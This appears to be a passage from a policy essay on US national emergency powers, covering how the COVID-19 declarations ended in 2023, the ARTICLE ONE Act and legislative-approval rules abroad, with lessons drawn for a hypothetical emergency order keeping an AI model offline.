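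The first resolution introduced under the act also suggests that the prospect of a forced vote can matter. In October 2005 George Miller, a California Democrat, proposed ending an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked it 14 days later, just before Miller would have gained the right to force a House vote. Bush was also under pressure from labour unions and some Republicans, so the resolution may not have been decisive. But a president who cares only moderately about an emergency may drop it rather than make allies defend it in public.

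The prospect of a veto also makes these votes a weaker record of what Congress thinks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, one House Republican who disliked the tariffs voted to keep them, explaining that with a veto coming, the resolution was more of "a political thing". Within an hour of the House vote, Trump threatened Republicans who crossed him. A member who defies the president in this way risks a primary challenge for a vote that will change nothing, so the tally may reflect fear of the president more than members' judgement of the emergency. A resolution's heavy defeat can also help the president. After the House votes of July 2023, it was hard to argue that the five sanctions emergencies lacked support in Congress.

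Congress's legal duty to review an emergency every six months has been close to worthless, but the right to force a vote has some value. A forced vote makes members defend an emergency they would rather not discuss, and it can push a president to drop a minor one, but it has not made a president give up an emergency that matters to him.

### What the new majorities can do in 2027

From January 2027 the Democrats will have large majorities in both houses, but not two-thirds of either (Dorf 2026, *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*). They will control the House's rules, so they can let every day count toward the deadline for a vote on ending an emergency. In the Senate, they can pass a resolution to end one without the 60 votes that most bills need. If Trump renews the energy emergency, which otherwise lapses on 20 January, a resolution like Kaine's would probably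 pass both houses within weeks.

Trump could then veto it, and *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he has repeatedly hinted he will obstruct the Democrats' agenda. Dorf thinks some Republicans might join an override on a few issues, since Trump is a weakened president in his last term. This emergency doesn't look like one of those issues, because no Republican senator broke ranks on it in 2025. An override would need just as many Republican votes if Trump declared an emergency over AI. The majorities also couldn't keep an AI emergency going after he had ended it, except through a new law, which he could veto too.

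The spending power that Mathias mentioned in 1985 gives them more leverage. Some budget measures need only a simple majority in the Senate, and Democrats could refuse to fund things Trump wants until he gives way. But the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, can object to provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and a standoff could shut down the government. Withholding money also works better against a border wall, which costs billions, than against an order keeping an AI model offline, which takes a few officials and almost no money.

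Either house might also go to court. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over the border wall on the claim that Trump had spent money Congress had not approved. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the dispute was over, though Dorf expects its reasoning to hold. The appeals court did not let the House sue over claims that a president had merely broken a statute, and many complaints about an emergency declaration would be claims of that kind.

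Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. The Senate can ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies, so a committee could make an AI developer hand over its test results for a model under an emergency order. It would have much less power over the officials who issued the order. The law on Senate subpoenas exempts officials acting in their official capacity, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt.

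## How the COVID-19 emergencies ended in 2023

The only NEA resolution that has become law ended the national emergency over COVID-19 on 10 April 2023. Most of the pandemic rules that Americans knew best stayed in place because they depended on a different declaration, which ran for another month. Other COVID-19 declarations outlasted both, and a few are still in force as of December 2026.

### Six kinds of declaration

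The main American declarations all concerned the same pandemic but were "distinct, independent authorities", as the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) puts it. With the World Health Organization's declaration, there were six kinds:

| Declaration | Legal basis | Start | Renewals | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
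| Public health emergency | Section 319, Public Health Service Act | 31 January 2020, backdated to 27 January | 13, for up to 90 days each | Lapsed 11 May 2023 |
| National emergency | NEA | 13 March 2020 | 3, for a year each | Joint resolution, 10 April 2023 |
| Disaster declarations | Stafford Act | March 2020 | None needed | Disaster periods closed 11 May 2023 |
| Emergency use of tests, devices and drugs | Section 564, Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 2020 (drugs: 27 March) | None needed | Devices and tests 26 December 2026, drugs 29 June 2027 |
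| Liability shield for suppliers | PREP Act | 10 March 2020 | Extended in 2023 and 2024 | 31 December 2029, as set in December 2024 |
| International emergency | International Health Regulations | 30 January 2020 | Reviewed about every three months | Ended by the WHO, 5 May 2023 |

Health secretary Alex Azar declared the public health emergency. Section 319, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the secretary do so after consulting whichever health officials the secretary considers necessary. The declaration ends after 90 days, or earlier if the secretary declares that the emergency is over. The secretary can renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts", and must notify Congress within 48 hours, but Congress does not vote. The law sets no threshold of severity, as the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, points out. The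 NEA has the same gap.

The declaration itself gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) modest powers, mainly to make grants, sign contracts and investigate the disease. It became important because Congress and federal agencies kept making other powers and programmes depend on it. The secretary could waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules only while it was in force, and relief laws tied programmes to it in fields as far from health as telecommunications and military construction. By April 2023 the Congressional Research Service was warning Congress that it might be difficult to determine how the declaration's end would affect any particular programme.

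President Trump used the national emergency to call up reservists and give importers more time to pay duties, and the Education Department relied on it to pause student loan payments. The disaster declarations let the government pay for disaster assistance.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use an emergency use authorisation to allow a test, drug or vaccine into use before full approval. The liability shield under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects the companies that supply such products and the people who administer them from lawsuits over harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

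The WHO's declaration gave governments no new powers, only recommendations they could ignore. *How will the COVID-19 health emergency end?* (Ravelo, 2022) quotes Githinji Gitahi, who runs the charity Amref Health Africa, as saying it "doesn't change how countries make their own decision to move forward". But some private contracts depended on the declaration. Pfizer had licensed its COVID-19 drug Paxlovid to other manufacturers, and in countries not classed as low-income it would start collecting royalties only when the WHO ended the emergency.

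### The promise of 60 days' notice

In the first year of the public health emergency, states often did not know whether it would continue until shortly before it was due to expire. The Trump administration extended it only days before the deadline in April and July 2020, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2021). This alarmed the officials who run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. After complaints, HHS announced the next two renewals a couple of weeks ahead.

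In January 2021, soon after President Biden took office, acting health secretary Norris Cochran wrote to governors promising at least 60 days' notice before the emergency ended. Section 319 requires no advance notice to states, so a later secretary could have dropped the promise, but HHS kept it.

To give governors 60 days' notice, HHS had to decide within about 30 days of each 90-day renewal whether it would be the last, using data that would be two months old when the emergency ended. If governors had heard nothing by then, they could count on another renewal. This helped states plan, but it also meant that the emergency would run for another three months whenever officials were unsure.

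### From the January announcement to the April resolution

On 30 January 2023 the White House announced that it would extend both the public health emergency and the national emergency to 11 May and then end them. The announcement was in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023), which gave the president's position on two measures before the House that would have ended the emergencies immediately, one measure for each.

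The public health emergency was due to expire on 11 April, so health secretary Xavier Becerra renewed it two months early, from 11 February, to make the last 90-day period end on the chosen date. In a letter to governors, HHS (2023) described this as the planned final renewal and noted that it was giving 90 days' notice rather than the promised 60. HHS also cited evidence that, since the Omicron wave peaked at the end of January 2022, reported daily cases had fallen by 92%, deaths by over 80% and new hospital admissions by nearly 80%.

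These large falls don't explain the choice of date. The numbers in almost any month would look low compared with the peak of a huge wave. HHS had not said beforehand how far they would have to fall, and neither of the two American emergencies had exit criteria.

Within two days, the House passed a bill to end the public health emergency and a resolution to end the national emergency. The resolution passed on 1 February by 229 to 197. Paul Gosar sponsored it, and House Democrats had blocked his attempts in 2021. The Senate did not pass the bill, but the resolution could use the fast track in the National Emergencies Act. The Senate took the resolution from the Finance Committee on 28 March and passed it the next day by 68 to 23, according to Congress Docket.

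Support in the Senate had grown over the previous year. In March 2022 senators voted 48 to 47 for a similar resolution, which the House never passed, according to The Lobby News' *S.J.Res. 38*. In November 2022 they voted 62 to 36 for another.

The administration had opposed these efforts. The Office of Management and Budget objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2022) that the first resolution would curtail the government's response "unnecessarily and abruptly". In January 2023 it warned that the two House measures would cause "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty" in health care. Two months later the White House dropped its opposition to the resolution. The Washington Times (2023) quoted the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, as saying, "We are in a different place and time than we were in January." She argued that ending the national emergency a few weeks early would not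 disturb the rest of the plan. Biden signed the resolution on 10 April. The one-sentence law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-3* (2023), ended the national emergency 31 days earlier than he had intended.

The change of position was smaller than it looked, because most of what the White House had warned about in January, including the loss of Medicaid funding and the return of migrants expelled under Title 42, depended on the public health emergency, which the resolution did not affect. But the White House had answered both measures in one statement, and so had used the consequences of ending the public health emergency as an argument for keeping the national emergency.

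The resolution is also a weak precedent for congressional control. It got three-quarters of the votes cast in the Senate, but in the House it fell 55 votes short of two-thirds, so Congress probably could not have overridden a veto. It became law because Biden had already decided to end the emergency and saw little harm in doing so a month early.

### The WHO's decision of 5 May

The WHO came closer than the US government to stating exit criteria. The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, set three tests for an international emergency: an extraordinary event, a risk to other countries through international spread, and a possible need for a coordinated response. Logically, an emergency would end when it no longer met those tests. But Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University professor who served on the committee reviewing the regulations, told Ravelo that the WHO had been "haphazard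 and inconsistent in ending emergencies". He wanted the treaty to specify a process and criteria for ending them.

The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, makes the final decision on ending an emergency, with advice from a committee of outside experts. In April 2022 he presented a plan for ending the COVID-19 emergency that year, according to the WHO's *Statement on the eleventh meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022). The WHO also wanted at least 70% of every country's population vaccinated by the start of July, but this was not a condition for ending the emergency.

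By July reported cases were rising again, and the committee unanimously advised Tedros to continue the emergency. Several of its reasons, listed in WHO (2022), concerned governments more than the virus. Countries were testing less, explaining the risks badly and not matching their precautions to the level of infection. An emergency justified this way could continue almost indefinitely, because some governments will always respond poorly.

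In October the committee asked for better surveillance of the virus, the capacity to bring back precautions quickly, vaccination of the people most at risk, fairer access to treatments and stronger preparation for pandemics. It expected that "meaningful progress" on these would allow the emergency to end at a future meeting (WHO, 2022), but it didn't say how much progress would be enough.

Progress on that list was uneven. In January 2023, 89% of health workers and 81% of people over 60 worldwide had completed a first course of vaccine, according to the WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023). By the 4 May meeting, the figures were 89% and 82% (WHO, 2023). Tedros said at that meeting that countries were reporting much less surveillance data and that access to life-saving treatment was still unequal.

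In January Tedros had cited more than 170,000 reported deaths in eight weeks. By May, however, deaths and hospital and intensive care admissions were all declining, and most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection. The committee applied the treaty's three tests again and concluded that COVID-19 would keep spreading and evolving but was no longer unusual or unexpected. Tedros ended the emergency the next day. He stressed that the disease was still a threat, according to CIDRAP's *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency, warns of continued health threat*.

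This was probably the right decision, but the October list did not settle it. The WHO still rated the global risk as high when it ended the emergency. Its experts had accepted that a serious danger can become permanent, and that governments should then handle it by ordinary means. To prepare for the change, the committee had asked in January whether vaccines and tests with the WHO's emergency approval would lose it when the emergency ended. By May it had learned that they would not.

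### What ended on 11 May, and what continued

The public health emergency lapsed on 11 May 2023. The Federal Emergency Management Agency closed its COVID-19 disaster periods the same day, and the last states with their own declarations ended them within a week, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2023).

The lapse of the public health emergency also ended a policy at the Mexican border. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used a public health law, often called Title 42, to order immigration officials to expel certain migrants. That law doesn't require an emergency declaration, but the CDC had written its order to last until the public health emergency expired, unless the agency ended it sooner. The Biden administration had tried to end it sooner, but the courts had kept it in place. In January, the White House had given the likely arrival of thousands more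 migrants a day as one of its two main reasons for not ending the health emergency immediately.

The liability shield continued. Two days before the lapse, HHS changed the finding behind it from an existing emergency to a "credible risk" that COVID-19 would cause another one. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) relied on that risk again and extended the shield to the end of 2029. Although it's reasonable to want companies to keep making vaccines between waves, this finding would let HHS keep the shield for as long as the virus exists, because the risk of another COVID-19 emergency will last that long.

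The emergency use authorisations also continued. In August 2025 health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the end of the authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA approved updated vaccines through the ordinary process, but with tighter limits on who could get them, as Deseret News (2025) reported. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of the remaining products. The declarations for tests, protective masks and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2*. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) dates the declaration for drugs to 27 March 2020. That declaration will end on 29 June 2027, more than four years after the public health emergency ended.

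In a statement quoted by the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, Kennedy presented the decision as proof that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". He gave companies 180 days to adjust for devices and a year for drugs. They might need the time for products such as Paxlovid, which, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, is fully approved for certain adults but available to adolescents only under an emergency authorisation.

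### Medicaid and telehealth

Health insurance was the hardest part to unwind. Early in the pandemic, Congress offered states extra Medicaid money if they kept people enrolled until the public health emergency ended. States normally check regularly whether each person still qualifies, but with removals suspended for three years, enrolment grew past 90 million and included many people whose incomes had risen above the limit. Under those rules, the date when states lost the extra money and restarted removals would have depended on when the health secretary let the emergency lapse.

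In December 2022, Congress passed a spending law for 2023 that gave Medicaid a timetable independent of the emergency declaration. States could start removing people from Medicaid in April 2023, and the extra money shrank in stages over the rest of that year. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the expansions of Medicaid, children's health insurance and food aid were to be phased out by May 2024.

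A month after that law passed, the White House announced the end of the emergency. The timing suggests that the government had kept the declaration in place at least as much because of Medicaid as because of the virus.

The same law extended Medicare's looser telehealth rules, which let older patients see a doctor by video from home, to the end of 2024. Congress has extended them several times since. They lapsed in October 2025 for about six weeks, when a budget dispute that was not about telehealth shut down the government.

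By September 2024 states had removed about 25 million people from Medicaid, according to KFF, a health policy research group. States removed roughly seven in ten of them for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form or a letter sent to an old address, without finding that they no longer qualified. Many later re-enrolled or found other insurance, so the number left without coverage was much smaller than 25 million. The transition law gave states more than a year and protected their budgets from a sudden loss, but many states still had outdated addresses and slow systems for checking who qualified.

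### Too late or too abrupt?

In September 2022 Biden said in a television interview that the pandemic was over. HHS then renewed the public health emergency three more times. Critics, most of them Republicans, thought the administration was extending the emergency to keep the programmes attached to it.

The White House replied in a January 2023 statement that the emergency did not restrict anyone, since the declarations imposed no mask or vaccine mandates and no limits on schools or businesses. Those details were true, but this partly supported the critics' argument, because it meant the declarations now served mainly to provide money and exemptions. The expulsion of migrants was also a serious restriction, and the White House acknowledged in the same statement that it would end with the public health emergency.

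A better defence is that Congress had tied health insurance to the emergency, so the secretary could not end the emergency without disrupting coverage. This puts much of the blame on the law Congress wrote in 2020. If that law had given the Medicaid rules their own end date, HHS could have judged the emergency on health grounds alone, and might well have ended it in 2022.

Others objected that the ending was too abrupt. The Network for Public Health Law stressed that it was "not merely symbolic". One effect was a loss of data, because HHS could require laboratories to report COVID-19 test results only while the public health emergency lasted. CDC (2023) expected to lose mostly negative results, since laboratories might still have to report positive ones under other rules. But without the negative results, officials can't calculate what share of tests is positive, which can be an early sign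 of a new wave. Ending the emergency therefore removed some of the evidence officials would need to judge whether they had ended it too soon.

Supporters of the May date could cite the 90 days' notice and the Medicaid timetable. HHS also kept issuing guidance until the end, and its *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* lists a telehealth fact sheet from 10 May. If the disease had surged again, the health secretary could have declared a new emergency within a day.

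Both criticisms have some force. The declarations probably lasted longer than the virus justified, and a few useful powers, such as the one over test results, ended with them only because Congress had given those powers the same end date.

### Lessons for other emergencies

The most useful step came late, when Congress gave Medicaid's pandemic provisions their own end date. Other programs would probably become tied to an AI emergency in the same way. Suppose the government kept a model offline and, for as long as the declaration lasted, Congress paid hospitals that had relied on it. The hospitals would then have a financial reason to want the emergency to continue, and an official who thought the danger had passed would hesitate to cut off their money. Congress could avoid this by ending the payments on a fixed date.

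Advance notice would also help when an AI emergency ends, but different people would need it. In 2023 it mainly helped hospitals and state agencies, which had to retrain staff and change their billing. The developer of a restricted AI model would want the restriction to end at once, but people at risk from the model's return, such as network operators with security flaws to fix, would need warning. Officials would also need the option to cancel the planned end if new evidence arrived during the notice period. HHS kept that option in 2023 by telling governors only that it was "planning" for a final renewal.

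A transition law is harder to count on. Congress passed the Medicaid timetable almost three years into the pandemic, as part of a large spending law that both parties had strong reasons to pass. An AI emergency might last only weeks, and Congress might be deadlocked throughout, so the law that creates the emergency power would have to include the transition rules.

The evidence used in 2023 would help much less in deciding whether to end an AI emergency. COVID-19 became less deadly as people gained immunity, and officials could watch deaths fall while daily life returned to normal. A model causes no harm while an order keeps it offline, so officials would learn little from a few quiet months about what it would do back in service, and they would need to test the model itself.

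A new declaration could also have restored many of the same measures if HHS had ended the emergency too soon. If an AI developer publishes a model's weights after an order ends, anyone can copy them, and a new declaration would not recover the copies.

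## Emergencies that expire unless the legislature approves them

Under the NEA, the president can keep an emergency going for as long as Congress does nothing. Under an affirmative approval rule, an official can still declare an emergency and act at once, but the emergency ends after a short fixed period unless the legislature votes to continue it.

At present, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force by sustaining the president's veto of a resolution to end it. Under affirmative approval, the president would need a majority in both houses, and either house could end the emergency by not passing the approval resolution. The veto, which has protected emergencies since *Chadha*, would no longer help the president, who would want the resolution to pass.

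According to the testimony published by the Niskanen Center, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested within months of that ruling that Congress create a fast track for laws confirming what the executive had done. In 1984 Joe Biden, then a senator, argued for powers that lapse after a set time. Current bills combine the two suggestions.

### The ARTICLE ONE Act

The leading bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act, named after the article of the Constitution that sets out Congress's powers. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced it in the House on 20 August 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

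Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a declaration ends after 30 calendar days, not counting the day the president issues it, unless a joint resolution approving it has become law. An approved emergency lasts until a year after the president sent the declaration to Congress. For each further year, the president must issue a renewal order and Congress must pass another resolution.

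Congress would vote on the powers as well as the emergency. The president must list the statutes he intends to use, and floor amendments could only remove a power from the resolution or add one from his list. Congress could agree that an AI emergency exists and let the president move money to deal with it, but refuse him the power to shut down communications networks. If he wanted another power later, he could use it for 30 days while Congress decided.

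The bill's fast track is quicker than the present one. In either house, a committee has ten calendar days to act before it loses control of the resolution. A simple majority of senators can then bring it to the floor after at most four hours of debate, so a minority can't filibuster. The House must wait until the third legislative day after the committee stage and then debates the resolution for two hours. If both houses start promptly, they can finish in two to three weeks even if their committees do nothing.

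Either house could still change these procedures, as the House did in 2025 when it stopped counting days, but that tactic would now work against the president. If House leaders stopped counting the committee's days, there would be no vote and the emergency would end on the thirtieth day. The 30-day limit is not a rule of either house, so neither can suspend it alone. The drawback is that leaders who dislike an emergency could let it expire without any member having to vote on it.

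If approval fails, the president may not declare another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. Without that bar, he could sign a new declaration every month. The bar also applies when Congress runs out of time, which seems harsh. The wording is open to dispute, because AI developers release new models every few months and a president could claim that each one creates new circumstances.

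When an emergency ends, officials must stop using its powers, return any transferred money they have not committed, and end contracts made under it. Penalties already incurred still stand. The president has to estimate at the outset how long the emergency will last, or state that he can't, but he doesn't have to name any condition that would end it. His reports go to the Speaker, the House minority leader and two committees. The House committee is Transportation and Infrastructure, which is an unusual choice for judging whether an AI model is safe.

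The bill has had support in both parties for seven years. In 2019 a Senate committee approved a version by 11 votes to 2, and 15 senators from both parties then asked for floor time, according to the Niskanen Center testimony. The House passed similar rules in December 2021 as part of a larger Democratic package, which the Senate did not pass. A House committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it never reached the floor, according to CongressDocket's *ARTICLE ONE Act*. To become law, the bill needs either the signature of a president whose powers it would cut or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

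### The exception for sanctions

An emergency that uses only IEEPA would stay under the present rules, so the president could keep renewing it each year by notice. The Senate committee added this exception in 2019 because many sanctions depend on IEEPA. Goitein wrote in Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers* that more than 30 sanctions programmes rested on IEEPA at the time, and that Congress was not eager to take responsibility for them.

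The exception covers most of the 51 emergencies that the Brennan Center counted as in force in early November 2026. The energy emergency would need approval at its next renewal, but the bulk-power emergency, declared under IEEPA, probably would not. The bill also would not have affected the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The 2026 text lacks the 2019 version's ban on presidents using IEEPA to impose tariffs, though the Supreme Court's ruling in February has made such a ban largely unnecessary.

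For AI this could be a serious gap. A president who described the danger as foreign, perhaps because hackers abroad were using an American model, could rely on IEEPA alone and never ask Congress for approval. Goitein notes that the statute lets him freeze the U.S. assets of anyone, including an American, if he thinks a foreign threat requires it. If he also used a power from any other emergency statute, the 30-day rule would apply to the whole emergency. Government lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to rely on IEEPA alone in an AI emergency.

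### Other American proposals

Cohen had introduced a stricter bill a year earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) also requires approval and yearly renewal, but it would limit each emergency to five years and bar any president from declaring one again over "substantially the same circumstances". A president could use emergency powers only to address the emergency itself, and could not use them to fund a project for which Congress had refused money. The president would report every three months instead of every six. But the bill's exception for sanctions is wider, and also covers emergencies that combine IEEPA with other sanctions laws or with a power to bar foreigners from entering the country.

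The 2025 bill sets a weaker time limit than the ARTICLE ONE Act. It gives a declaration 20 days on which the Senate is in session and 20 legislative days in the House, rather than 30 calendar days. Congress seldom meets five days a week, so 20 such days can take well over a month. House leaders also control when a legislative day ends, so leaders friendly to the president could slow the count and keep an emergency going without a vote.

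Two law professors, Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, want a shorter first period. Somin set out their proposal on 20 November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), arguing that Congress now has an opportunity to act. A declaration would last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, and Congress would have to pass new legislation to continue it, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The proposal also covers sanctions, with measures under IEEPA ending after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them.

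Somin and Braver doubt that deadlines are enough. They call for both new legislation and courts that do not defer to the president in the abstract of their chapter on emergency powers, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). A court could then reject a false emergency even if a friendly Congress had approved it.

Others accept the principle but disagree about the number of days. In an October 2026 report, the Brennan Center proposed 30 days followed by one-year extensions. Somin (2026) quotes the report with approval in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*. The Cato Institute has suggested 20 days, and 90 for IEEPA. Under a 2019 bill from Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden, a declaration would expire after 72 hours, according to Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations*.

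### Approval rules in other countries

Other democracies have used rules of this kind for decades:

| Country and law | First period | Approval needed | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Emergencies Act (1988) | 30 days for public order, 60 for international emergencies, 90 for public welfare, 120 for war | Confirmation by both houses | Up to the same period again, with confirmation |
| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | 7 days after ministers lay the regulations before Parliament | Both houses | Approved regulations lapse 30 days after ministers make them, but ministers can make new ones |
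| France, state of emergency law (1955) | 12 days | An act of parliament | For as long as the act provides |
| South Africa, constitution (1996) | 21 days | Majority of all members of the National Assembly | Up to 3 months each, with 60% of members needed after the first |

The British rule comes closest to pure affirmative approval. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them "unless during that period each House of Parliament passes a resolution approving them", according to *Part 2 Emergency powers*. Even approved regulations end after 30 days. However, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* expressly lets ministers make new ones and sets no limit on how many times, so preventing repeated renewal depends on Parliament's willingness to refuse approval. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes these powers as a last resort.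 In 2020 ministers responded to COVID-19 with public health law and a new statute instead.

Under the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act*, a declaration takes effect on the day the government issues it, and the government must put a motion to confirm it before both houses within seven sitting days. If either house votes the motion down, the emergency ends. But the act sets no deadline for the vote, so the declaration stays in force while a house is still debating. In that case, a public order emergency expires after 30 days.

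South Africa has the strictest rule in the table, but its government avoided that rule during COVID-19. Ministers declared a state of disaster under a different law, which let them extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice, without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. An American president facing a strict approval rule could similarly avoid it by using the DPA or export controls, which need no declaration. An approval rule is therefore less effective when the government has other powers it can use instead.

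### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, took South Africa's idea further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorist attacks. He would let the executive act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or up to two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, a two-month extension would need 60% of the legislature, a second one 70%, and every later extension 80%.

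Ackerman argues that in the first weeks after an attack, hardly anyone dares to vote against the government, so an ordinary majority is easy to get and proves little. Fear later fades, but by then the government is used to its powers and its party will keep supporting them. Raising the threshold gives the decision to the opposition just when its members can risk voting no. A government that knows it will soon need their votes also has reason to use its powers sparingly from the start.

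His scheme, if applied to Congress, would let 21 senators or 88 representatives end an emergency after about six months. Today, ending one over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

### Canada in February 2022

Canada's act was first used on 14 February 2022, when Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. Lorry drivers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules had occupied the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The government then banned certain gatherings, compelled tow-truck companies to clear vehicles, and had banks freeze protesters' accounts.

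Two days later, the minister presented the motion for confirmation, the government's reasons and a report on its consultations with the provinces, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The House of Commons began its debate on 17 February. It could not debate the next day because police were clearing the streets around Parliament and told members to stay away, according to CPC(M-L), a small communist party that followed the events closely. On 21 February the Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The Senate began its debate the following day, and several senators were sharply critical. Trudeau revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the Senate could vote.

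The emergency had lasted nine days out of a possible thirty. The government said it ended the emergency because the police had cleared the protest, but they had already done so by the time the Commons voted. Some critics suspected that Trudeau feared losing in the Senate. Whatever his reasons, the pending vote required him to defend the emergency in public every day it continued, which no American president has to do.

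The act also requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days of the end of every emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeals judge, heard the prime minister, other ministers and police chiefs testify in public, and reported in February 2023 with 56 recommendations. He concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the act's very high threshold, but acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, as Canadian courts later did. He blamed much of the crisis on poor policing and on governments that failed to work together, and criticised the lack of a proper way for people to get their accounts unfrozen.

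An inquiry comes too late to end an emergency, but officials who know that one is coming will keep better records and may think harder about each extra week. Rouleau's inquiry was limited because the government refused to show him the legal advice it had relied on, but the ARTICLE ONE Act has no comparable provision. After an AI emergency, such an inquiry could establish whether the model had been as dangerous as officials believed, which a vote in the first month could not.

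### South Korea in December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, accusing his opponents of working against the state. The military command then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and sent troops to the building. Members climbed over fences to get in while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Around 1 a.m., the Assembly, which has 300 members, voted 190 to 0 to demand that Yoon lift martial law. Eighteen of the votes came from his own party. He agreed to do so at about 4:30 a.m. The Assembly impeached him later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

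South Korea's constitution lets martial law continue without legislative approval, but the president must lift it if a majority of all legislators demand it, and he cannot veto that demand. The legislature has used this power to end martial law within six hours. Congress gave itself a similar power in 1976 and lost it in 1983.

The night also exposed a weakness in any rule that requires the legislature to act to end an emergency. The opposition needed 151 members inside the chamber, so Yoon had a reason to keep them out, and a better organised operation might have done it. Under affirmative approval, a president gains nothing by keeping members out, because an assembly that can't meet can't extend his powers. But affirmative approval would have left Yoon with his emergency powers until the first deadline. The two rules work well together, because the legislature can vote to end an abuse quickly,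 and an emergency that people have stopped thinking about expires without a vote.

### Do legislatures approve whatever they are asked?

Legislatures often approve emergencies that would otherwise expire. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, and nobody in the Senate voted against. Parliament extended it five more times, for a total of nearly two years, and later made some of its powers permanent. In the British Parliament's debates of 2003–04, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25*, one speaker observed that a government with a majority would normally get its emergency regulations approved, and wanted ministers to have to pass a full act after the initial period.

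Congress's passivity probably has deeper causes than any voting rule. The law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Huq & Ginsburg on Congressional Power* (2026), attribute it to the way Congress organises its work and to electoral incentives. Members who don't want to oppose a president of their own party won't become more willing to do so because the vote is to approve an emergency instead of to terminate it.

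The emergencies disputed since 2019 roughly show what the ARTICLE ONE Act would have changed. The border emergency would have ended after about a month, much as it would have under the 1976 rule. The COVID-19 national emergency would have been in doubt by March 2022, when the Senate narrowly voted to end it. The energy emergency would probably have survived in 2025, because Senate Republicans stayed united behind it. In January 2027, however, the new Democratic majorities could end it by not voting to renew it.

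Requiring Congress to approve emergencies does little to limit the president while his party controls both houses and stays united, but it limits him a great deal once his party loses either house. That is a gain, since control of Congress changes often and emergencies have lasted for decades. A yearly vote also ends emergencies that nobody cares enough to defend. And if a majority approves an emergency after an open debate, the president has its consent, which he doesn't have when he renews an emergency by signing a notice.

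AI makes the objection harder to answer in one respect. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could lead officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Members of Congress would then be voting on a prediction, and the officials asking for approval would hold most of the evidence. The ARTICLE ONE Act would let the Speaker, the House minority leader and the two committees demand further information. In an AI emergency, this information would need to include the model's test results.

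### Can a minority end a power that is still needed?

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, it takes a majority of only one house to vote an emergency down, even if the president and the other house think the danger is real. Since 1981, the parties have split control of the House, Senate and White House more often than not. An opposition party might refuse approval to hurt the president or to get something unrelated in return.

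The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* replies that a failure to renew may simply reflect disagreement about whether the crisis continues, which is what the legislature ought to be debating. It also argues that when a danger is obvious, members who end the powers will be held responsible for what happens next, and few would take that risk in the middle of an attack. Congress can also keep a measure in force by passing an ordinary law.

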